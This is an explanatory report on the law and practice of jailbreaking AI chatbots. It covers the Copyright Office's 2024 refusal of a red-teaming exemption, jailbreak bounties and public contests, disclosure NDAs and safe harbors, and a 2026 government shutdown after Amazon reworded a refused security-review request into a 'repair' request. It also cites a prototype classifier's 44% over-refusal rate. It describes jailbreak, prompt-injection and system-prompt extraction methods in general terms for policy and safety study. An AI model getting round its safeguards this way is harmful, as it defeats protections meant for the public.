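A tester who faces no risk under hacking law may still face some under copyright law. Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to "circumvent" any technical lock that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress was worried about piracy, because anyone can make perfect copies of a digital film or song. But the offense is breaking the lock, so someone who breaks the encryption on a film disc can violate Section 1201 even if she never copies the film.

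Copyright law is relevant to chatbots because computer programs are copyrighted works too. An AI product usually contains several programs besides the model, including the interface, filters that check prompts and answers, and software that tracks each customer's usage, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Copyright probably protects at least some of these programs. A company could therefore argue that a novelist who got past a filter had broken a lock on its software, even though she only wanted a gory scene.

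That argument depends on two definitions. To circumvent a measure is to descramble, decrypt, avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the copyright owner's authority. "Bypass" sounds much like jailbreaking. But the measure must also effectively control access, meaning that a person must ordinarily apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password clearly meets this test, but it is much less clear that a chatbot's refusal does.

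### How exemptions work

Congress expected the ban to stop some people with lawful purposes, so every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. The Register has to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, but doesn't have to agree with it. Petitioners must show that what they want to do doesn't infringe copyright, and that Section 1201 is stopping them or probably will within three years.

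The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, including one that lets people jailbreak their phones and another that protects good-faith security research. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* dates the security research exemption to 2015.

### The request for an AI exemption

Many people who test AI models are looking for racist or otherwise harmful answers, which may not count as security flaws. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Jonathan Weiss petitioned in 2023 to exempt research into bias in generative AI models. The Copyright Office labeled the proposal Class 4.

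The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security research, and a group of academics that included Longpre then asked for a broader exemption covering all good-faith research into "trustworthiness". Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) specifies that this would not be limited to security or safety. The council's examples included manipulating a system into racial discrimination and getting it to produce synthetic images of child abuse, though no copyright exemption could have made producing such images lawful.

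Tim Boucher, who works in online safety, said in a statement written for the council to submit that a service had banned him that year for this kind of testing. The Justice Department also took the researchers' side, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes. Its support matters because it would prosecute violations of Section 1201, which can be crimes when committed for profit. The department's letter may also reassure AI testers who are unsure whether its 2022 policy on hacking prosecutions covers them, though the letter doesn't change that policy.

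NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) also supported an exemption. But NTIA doubted that several items on the researchers' list legally counted as access controls, a doubt that later proved important. If the Register agreed, NTIA wanted her to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty itself burdened research.

The main opponents of the exemption included the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, a coalition of copyright owners, and ACT, a trade group for app developers, but no AI companies. The disc licensors feared that an exemption for anything containing AI would soon apply to disc players. A lawyer for the copyright owners said it would reach "any computer under the sun". The coalition also called the request a back door to new law on a technology that Congress was still studying.

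Their best argument was that the companies' terms of service, rather than copyright law, stopped the research, and the Copyright Office can't release anyone from a contract.

### The Register's view of each technique

Shira Perlmutter, the Register, largely agreed with that argument, and in October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption. She first narrowed the request to AI systems that run on a company's servers, because the researchers' complaints about accounts and usage limits applied only to those systems. Nobody had shown that Section 1201 was hindering research on downloaded models.

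She also found a flaw in the proposed wording. For these systems, it would have exempted only research done with the permission of the owner or operator, which doesn't need an exemption.

Perlmutter called the research itself valuable and probably noninfringing. If copyright applied at all, she thought, every part of the test for fair use (the rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work) would favor the researchers. The question was whether their methods bypassed any digital locks on copyrighted work.

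**Opening new accounts.** A login is a classic access control, and hacking one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers had described opening a new account after a ban, using a different credit card and phone number, or borrowing a colleague's account. Most federal trial courts have held that entering valid credentials isn't circumvention, even when the person has no right to use them. Perlmutter accepted this but added that she wasn't approving of the conduct. Coming back after a personal ban is still one of the riskier things a hobbyist can do under the CFAA.

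A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. It requires the user to wait, not to enter a password or any other information, so Perlmutter concluded that it doesn't control access in the legal sense. Some researchers program their software to pause for longer after each error message, a method OpenAI's documentation explains. Perlmutter considered this closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it. She had little evidence about people who spread their requests over several internet addresses, but thought this probably fell outside Section 1201 as well.

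**Jailbreak prompts.** The safeguards described to her were filters, hidden instructions added to the user's prompt, and the model's training. She found that none of them requires a user to enter anything special to gain access, since an almost endless variety of prompts already gets through. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt. What happens to the user afterwards depends on how the company interprets its terms.

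This is close to the position of Siva Kumar and colleagues on hacking law, and far from Kilovaty's. Perlmutter thought that strings of apparently random characters, which Kilovaty used as his example, came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that they qualified.

As with hacking law, a company would have a better argument if it relaxed the safeguard only for verified customers, because a credential would then affect what a user can get. But it would still have to identify the copyrighted work that the jailbreaker had reached, which may be difficult. Perlmutter noted that nobody has settled whether copyright protects AI models, and that people who use a model through a website may never have access to the model itself.

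Perlmutter thought a Section 1201 claim over fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards would face several problems. One was that people sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for something harmless.

**Extracting hidden instructions.** NTIA argued that using a jailbreak prompt to obtain a model's system prompt would be circumvention when the developer had trained the model not to reveal it. The Register, Perlmutter, disagreed, but said only that jailbreak prompts, as the researchers had described them, were unlikely to be covered by the ban on circumvention.

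NTIA had the stronger argument on this point. A system prompt is the company's own text, and copyright may protect a long one, whereas someone who gets a chatbot to write a rude poem hasn't obtained anything the company wrote. OpenEvidence's Section 1201 claim against Pathway concerned an attempt to extract a system prompt, but no court ruled on it. Of the methods the researchers described, extracting a system prompt is the one whose legality is least certain.

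### Why she blamed the companies' control of their platforms

The researchers also had to show that they could do their work if Section 1201 did not apply. In their evidence, Perlmutter repeatedly found obstacles other than Section 1201.

One group of researchers had wanted to test Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, but repeated jailbreak attempts got their accounts suspended, so they ran only a small experiment. They didn't claim that fear of copyright law had affected their plans. Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, opened two more accounts and finished his project. Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened Southen under Section 1201. She also noted that Longpre and colleagues cited nothing to support their claim that such bans cost researchers hundreds of dollars. Other researchers had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting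 any trouble.

Perlmutter then quoted Longpre and colleagues' own warning that a legal safe harbor doesn't prevent account suspensions. An exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't prevent them either, so it would not have got Boucher his account back.

NTIA was more willing to believe academics who said that Section 1201 discouraged them. It pointed out that breaking a contract may carry a lighter penalty than violating Section 1201, so a researcher might be willing to risk only a breach of contract. That is plausible, and Perlmutter's demand for specific abandoned projects is hard to meet because people seldom publish accounts of studies they didn't do.

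Still, few Section 1201 lawsuits are filed, and a researcher's fear of one should reflect that. *Unbalanced Interests*, a report from the Engelberg Center at New York University's law school, found only 12 with a meaningful connection to this part of the law between October 2021 and October 2024. One maker of design software brought five of them. All 12 also included ordinary copyright claims, which a jailbreaker who copies nothing would be unlikely to face.

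### Why some researchers called the refusal a partial win

Perlmutter refused the exemption mainly because she thought the common testing methods were probably legal already. HackerOne, which had asked for the exemption, called the result a partial victory. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, said in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) that good-faith researchers could now use those methods without fear.

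For hobbyists, the refusal may have been better than an exemption. An exemption would have protected only good-faith research, and Perlmutter warned that granting one could imply that everybody else was breaking the law. Her reasoning about whether jailbreak prompts circumvent anything doesn't depend on why a person writes them, so it applies to someone who jailbreaks for fun as much as to a professor.

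Her reasoning also helps people who publish jailbreaks. Section 1201 restricts circumvention and, separately, supplying others with tools for it. The exemptions granted every three years don't lift the second restriction, so an exemption might have protected researchers' testing but not their publication of the prompts they used. If a prompt isn't a means of circumvention, neither restriction applies to it.

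Ellis's "without fear" goes too far, however. Perlmutter's opinion doesn't bind a court, and she repeatedly limited it to the evidence she had. A company can still close a tester's account or accuse the tester of breach of contract, and hacking law still applies. The Copyright Office's general counsel emphasized in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* that the refusal was not a judgment on whether such research deserves protection.

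As a fallback, NTIA had suggested reading the existing exemption for security research to cover at least some AI testing, on the theory that a biased answer can be a security flaw. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had formally asked for that change. The change wouldn't have helped much, because the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission. She also had serious reservations about authorizing people to use a company's servers against its wishes, since AI models are expensive to run and the cost might lead companies to cut back free services.

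### The 2027 cycle

The Copyright Office opened the next round in June 2026 and accepted petitions for new exemptions until August 24. It announced ten proposed classes on October 28, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office's summary names only two subjects among them, software repair and an existing exemption for repairing medical devices, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI testing. If nobody has, the next chance will probably come in the round that ends in 2030.

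The security-research exemption looks likely to be renewed. Blaze and Bellovin (2026) asked for its renewal in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical devices, which faces opposition and needs a full review. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

Supporters of the ten proposals have until December 7, 2026, to submit their evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. Members of the public, such as the parent who tested a children's chatbot, can send a comment of up to 5,000 characters through a government website, though the Office expects legal arguments and evidence on a longer form.

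Perlmutter may well judge this round too. She has been in a court fight over who has the power to remove her, and on June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to suspend an order that keeps her in office, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report*. Earlier that month, the House of Representatives passed a bill to move powers from the Library of Congress to the Register. Mullin (2026) opposes the bill on behalf of EFF in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*.

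To get an AI exemption after the 2024 refusal, researchers will have to persuade the Register that Section 1201 probably forbids their methods, when she has already told them that it probably doesn't. A petition about extracting system prompts would have the best chance, because NTIA has already made the argument for it. But it would do little for parents or hobbyists, who mostly want to see what a chatbot will say.

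## 2025 to early 2026: Bug bounties, public contests and a standard safe-harbor text

Permission from the company removes most of the legal risk a tester faces, whether under the terms of service, hacking law or copyright law. Since 2024, outsiders have been able to get that permission, and sometimes money, by joining a bug bounty for jailbreaks. When Anthropic invited applications for a jailbreak bounty in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. (Anthropic had in fact been paying an invited group for such reports, as its own announcement mentioned.)

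### How a jailbreak bounty works

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's bounty than any other, because *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes it from start to finish. The bounty tested a new kind of safety classifier, which Anthropic trains on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

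Applicants said how much jailbreaking they had done and answered open-ended questions. Anthropic had one of its models score the answers for effort, skill and ethics. It received 800 applications and invited the 405 people with the highest scores, who included professors, full-time bounty hunters and newcomers. Anthropic counted 183 invitees as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

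Each entrant received access to the protected model, a description of how its defenses worked, and ten questions, which Anthropic judged safe to share, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The goal was a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten.

To grade the entries, Anthropic put the same questions to a version of the model without safeguards and turned its answers into checklists. An entrant's answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. HackerOne, which ran the program, told entrants which answers had passed and usually let them try once more. Payment rose with the number of passes, up to $15,000 per report.

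Sharma and colleagues set such a demanding goal because they were worried about novices. A novice trying to build a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional success isn't much use to him. Willison was disappointed by this choice because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. He has a point, since someone with training might need only the one answer he can't work out himself. Anthropic later acknowledged in a report on its safeguards that they protect less well against threats for which a small amount of help is enough.

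### Anthropic's invited bounty and public challenge

None of the invited entrants found a universal jailbreak in two months and, by Sharma and colleagues' estimate, more than 3,000 hours of work. The entrants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 counted. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had passing answers to more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about hours worked.

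One report seemed to show a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in its own setup, which let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic reasonably doesn't count this against the classifiers, but an attacker could have exploited the same mistake in a public product. Many of the other high-scoring entries exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points but contained little useful information.

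The bigger reservation is that the prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary requests people send to Claude. Nobody can jailbreak a model that refuses everything, so a good result against jailbreaks means little without a count of the harmless requests the system refused.

By February 2025 Anthropic had a version that refused only slightly more often than a model with no classifiers, and it invited anyone to attack a demonstration for a week. There were now eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours. The same number passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried it and failed.

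Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four entries did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of them, by Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. It had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It added prizes for the other two entries, which brought the total to $55,000, and paid none of the other participants.

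The public had an easier task than the invited entrants, which may help explain why it did in a week what they couldn't do in two months. An automatic grader judged each of the public's attempts immediately, whereas the invited entrants generally got one round of feedback on each report. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The cash prizes, which Anthropic announced on the third day, may also have kept people trying.

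The challenge also exposed faults in the grader, which refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question, presumably because they contained the kind of material that models learn to refuse. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

### Anthropic's later results

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty, with rewards of up to $25,000, and then moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report how four successive designs performed. By then the top reward was $35,000, with extra money for especially detailed answers. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got passing answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and as universal if it got passing answers to all eight.

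| Design | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The entrants influenced these designs. The first one checked questions and answers separately, and testers got past it by making each look harmless on its own, so Anthropic built a classifier that evaluates them together. The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests in a month-long trial on live traffic, far fewer than the 2024 prototype did.

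The last row is based on a single break, so the trend is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the final version had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with a chance of about 12% of seeing one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't, since one skilled person may send thousands. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions between versions. The improvement is probably real, but the bounty alone doesn't establish how large it is.

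According to a footnote in the paper, bounty entrants found no universal jailbreak in the third design, but expert testers working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An unclaimed bounty therefore doesn't show that a universal jailbreak is impossible.

### OpenAI's bio bug bounties

OpenAI opened its first jailbreak bounty on biological and chemical weapons in July 2025. It covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of the company's questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several different prompts. It invited testers it already trusted and considered applications from others. OpenAI (2025) offered the same rewards for GPT-5 that autumn but added the condition that the prompt must not trigger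 moderation.

In spring 2026, OpenAI offered a similar bounty for GPT-5.5, but only in its desktop coding app. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 reward, but dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. OpenAI could give smaller awards at its discretion.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned this into a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). People can apply at any time by giving their name, affiliation and experience. They need an existing ChatGPT account, so a researcher OpenAI has banned may have trouble joining. Since July 27, the program has covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says it will tell participants when that changes.

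OpenAI has disclosed far less than Anthropic about results. When it announced a higher reward in July, it didn't say whether anyone had won the old one, how many people had taken part or how long they had spent. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it doubled the reward because nobody was winning it, because too few skilled people were applying, or because the new model was more dangerous.

### Gray Swan's contests and a third-party buyer

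Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs contests that are much easier to enter. Almost 2,000 people took part in its month-long contest in spring 2025, making 1.8 million attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prize pool was $171,800.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, explains that contestants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools, without knowing which company's model they were facing. In one scenario, they tried to make a shopping assistant buy a gun when it had information that its customer was 14. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and contestants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes. Contestants could win prizes for the most breaks, for speed and for being first.

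Every model in the contest failed on every forbidden behavior at least once. Attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when contestants chatted with the agent, which is closer to jailbreaking, and in 27.1% when they used prompt injection, planting instructions in something the agent would read, such as a web page. The contest's overall success rate combines the two methods, so it isn't a good measure of jailbreaking.

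After the contest, the organizers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in it. Most of the models broke their rules on nearly every behavior within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that had beaten the toughest models tended to work on the weaker ones too. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, so the problem won't necessarily fade as models improve. A later Gray Swan contest dealt only with prompt injection, and its 464 participants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

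A jailbreaker can also sell to someone other than the developer. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for generative AI, collects jailbreaks from researchers around the world and tries all of them on each new model. When a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 made headlines in June 2026, 0DIN announced that it already had eleven that worked. 0DIN is in the business of finding jailbreaks, so it has a reason to advertise the number, and the number doesn't show whether any of the eleven unblocked something dangerous. Still, old techniques can work on new models, and a buyer that tests many companies' models will notice this sooner than a developer that tests only its own.

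### What the numbers can show

Companies keep paying for public jailbreaking, which suggests that it is not just vandalism. Outsiders find weaknesses that companies want to know about, and they do it cheaply. Anthropic's first bounty cost about $20 per hour of work, using the researchers' central estimate of 4,720 hours. Gray Swan's prize pool comes to less than $3 per successful attack.

A bounty that nobody wins is harder to interpret. Entrants have applied, passed a screening and accepted the terms, and a criminal with a good jailbreak has reasons not to enter. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer earned payment if it was at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to develop a stronger attack, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They also caution that their estimate of hours relies on participants' self-reports.

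In April 2026, the month OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 bounty, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in the same model within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS connects such quick results with an automated method the institute had developed two months earlier. The institute has also had help that bounty entrants don't get. While it was testing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI met its testers about once a week and built special configurations for them, and the testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. A real attacker wouldn't have that help either, but a well-funded one might have the tools and the time.

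Other features of bounties instead make a model look weaker than it is. Entrants know the questions in advance, and in Anthropic's case they also knew how the defenses worked. They learn from the grader whether an answer is correct, while someone who wanted a chemical weapon would have to test the instructions by following them.

The companies also choose what to test. These bounties pay for answers about weapons of mass destruction, which is sensible if the goal is to prevent the worst outcomes. But a $50,000 bounty for a biology jailbreak doesn't help a parent who wants to know whether a children's chatbot will discuss self-harm, and she has no more reason to trust the chatbot if nobody wins the bounty. A hobbyist who gets a rude poem out of a model wouldn't earn anything either, though he could have entered Anthropic's public challenge or Gray Swan's contests, where nobody asked about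 his affiliation.

### The terms that entrants accept

Private bounties usually require participants to keep their findings confidential. OpenAI's terms for all the bounties up to GPT-5.5 put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA, and its permanent program also requires one. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave), outside the program without its express consent. It has also required entrants to document how they developed their attacks and to accept its terms for storing and using their data.

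Unlike coordinated disclosure, these NDAs set no date after which the finder may publish. Even after the company fixes a jailbreak, the researcher who reported it may never be able to describe her work, put it on her résumé in any detail or warn people that a similar weakness might exist elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that entrants can't be sure they may tell a second company whose model has the same weakness. They want explicit exceptions for telling such companies and for telling governments.

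Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. Posters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had similar objections to the GPT-5.5 bounty. They complained that the NDA would silence participants, that people whose submissions OpenAI rejected would have no recourse, and that anyone outside the program had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. One poster said they were very interested in the subject but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

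A handful of comments can't show how many skilled people stayed away from the bounty. But if even a few of the best did, it was a weaker test, and OpenAI would have no way of knowing how much weaker.

There is a serious case for secrecy. If a jailbreak gets a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing it could contribute to many deaths, and nobody can take it back. Anthropic's report on its safeguards lists an attacker obtaining someone else's unpublished universal jailbreak as one way those safeguards could fail, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. Publishing a jailbreak may be dangerous even after a company has blocked it, because small changes can revive it, as Pliny found, and the Gray Swan results suggest that it may still work on another company's model.

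These are good reasons for keeping the prompt and the model's answers secret, perhaps for a very long time, but not for hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to fix it. Anthropic evidently agrees that some things are safe to publish, because its own papers describe in general terms the kinds of attack that got past its classifiers. The NDA stops the people who found those attacks from doing the same. If a jailbreak is likely to work on other companies' models, that is a reason to tell those companies, which the NDA discourages.

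Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in outline after a fix or a set period. This seems right, and the companies would risk little except some embarrassment. It might even help them, because OpenAI's NDA covers "findings", which on a plain reading includes the finding that a model held up well. An independent expert who spent a month failing to break GPT-5.5 may therefore not be free to vouch for it.

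### HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor

A bug bounty protects only the people it admits. For everyone else, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe-harbor promise for AI research in January 2026, which any company using its platform can adopt. It builds on a similar text for conventional security research that HackerOne introduced in 2022. New programs now get the 2022 text by default, but a company has to opt in to the AI version.

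A company that adopts the text recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized activity, which matters because liability under the CFAA depends largely on authorization. The company also promises not to take legal action over such research, grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it, and agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. HackerOne's guidance lists "safety bypasses" and unintended outputs as examples of what the text covers, so jailbreaks are clearly included. Their inclusion fixes one of the main defects that Longpre and colleagues found in the safe harbors of 2024.

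The safe-harbor promise applies only to AI systems that the company making it owns or controls. If the seller of the children's chatbot adopted the text and had built the product on Claude, the parent would have a promise from the seller but not from Anthropic. A company could also adopt the text, display the badge and still not pay for jailbreaks, which Anthropic's public bounty for security flaws doesn't cover. The text doesn't protect research done for extortion, so it wouldn't cover the blackmailer.

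A more important gap is that HackerOne's list of commitments doesn't mention accounts, so it provides a legal safe harbor but not a technical one. A suspended researcher might be able to use the exemption from the terms of service to argue her case, but the company doesn't promise to keep her account open or restore it.

Under HackerOne's guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and if they can't, they should look to common practice among researchers. That is fairer than the "final and sole discretion" Anthropic has reserved in its security bounty, but HackerOne names no one to settle a dispute, so a company could keep disagreeing until the researcher gave up. For conventional security work, HackerOne also uses the Justice Department's definition of good faith, which includes the troublesome word "solely", and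 advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

According to the guidance, a company cannot withdraw the safe-harbor promise for work already done unless there is clear evidence of bad faith, in which case the protection never applied. The promise also should not depend on terms that a researcher accepts only when she submits a report, since that would leave it unclear whether her earlier testing was protected. A company can stop offering the promise for future work, but it has to ask its HackerOne representative to turn the setting off. A researcher would be wise to save a dated copy of the page before she starts.

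HackerOne's announcement of the safe-harbor text named no AI developer that had adopted it. The announcement listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the text. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside testing more tightly, and that neither answered its request for comment. OpenAI, for instance, has its own network of vetted testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year on tasks it assigns. Companies that adopt the text get a badge on their HackerOne page, so testers can check whether a company has adopted it.

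None of this binds prosecutors. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne had asked the Justice Department how the department's 2022 policy applies to AI research, and that it wrote its own safe-harbor text partly because the department had not given guidance.

### The European Union's code of practice

The strongest written promise to outside testers is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

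Companies that sign the chapter agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their models and not to take legal or technical retaliation against them for testing a model or publishing the results. Technical retaliation would naturally include closing an account, so the code combines the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues asked for. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would make a serious risk worse.

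This differs greatly from a bounty NDA that never expires. The exception would probably cover a working jailbreak for biological weapons, where the case for secrecy is strongest, but the company would have to justify the delay instead of relying on a signed NDA. The promise covers evaluators, not customers in general. An unaffiliated researcher might qualify if a company accepted her as an evaluator. A hobbyist in Berlin who jailbreaks a chatbot is still subject to the same terms of service, and the company can close his account.

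## June 2026: A reported jailbreak leads the US government to restrict a model

In June 2026, the US government responded to a jailbreak by restricting the model. Everyone lost access to it, whereas closing a jailbreaker's account affects only that person. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the model's developer, rather than from a hobbyist.

### From release to shutdown

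On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, having doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch.

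Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find ways around those safeguards. According to CNAS, the documentation published with the model already recorded one jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute had jailbroken single exchanges within hours and longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic claimed only that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

On June 10, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny, who had said that companies never fully patched his finds, publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls this an "alleged" jailbreak. Neither Anthropic nor the administration blamed him for the restriction that followed.

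On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the concerns himself, according to media reports cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

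Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not specify. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export-control directive, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

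The directive barred every foreign national from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. CNAS and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describe the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

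The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. The date of first contact matters more, because without it outsiders can't judge whether Amazon followed coordinated disclosure.

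### What Amazon's researchers got the model to do

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer who had questioned why anyone would sign an NDA to report a flaw. Anthropic showed her the Amazon report privately and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, which she runs, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

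By her account, Amazon's researchers gave the model open-source programs with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when they asked for that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and attackers also want to find flaws.

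Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, since defenders find, fix and test every day. She is persuasive that the work is valuable, but less persuasive that it wasn't a bypass. Fable 5 refused to look for the flaws, then found them after the request was reworded, which is a jailbreak even if the output was harmless.

Anthropic calls it a minor bypass that only unlocked some of the probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, the company reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

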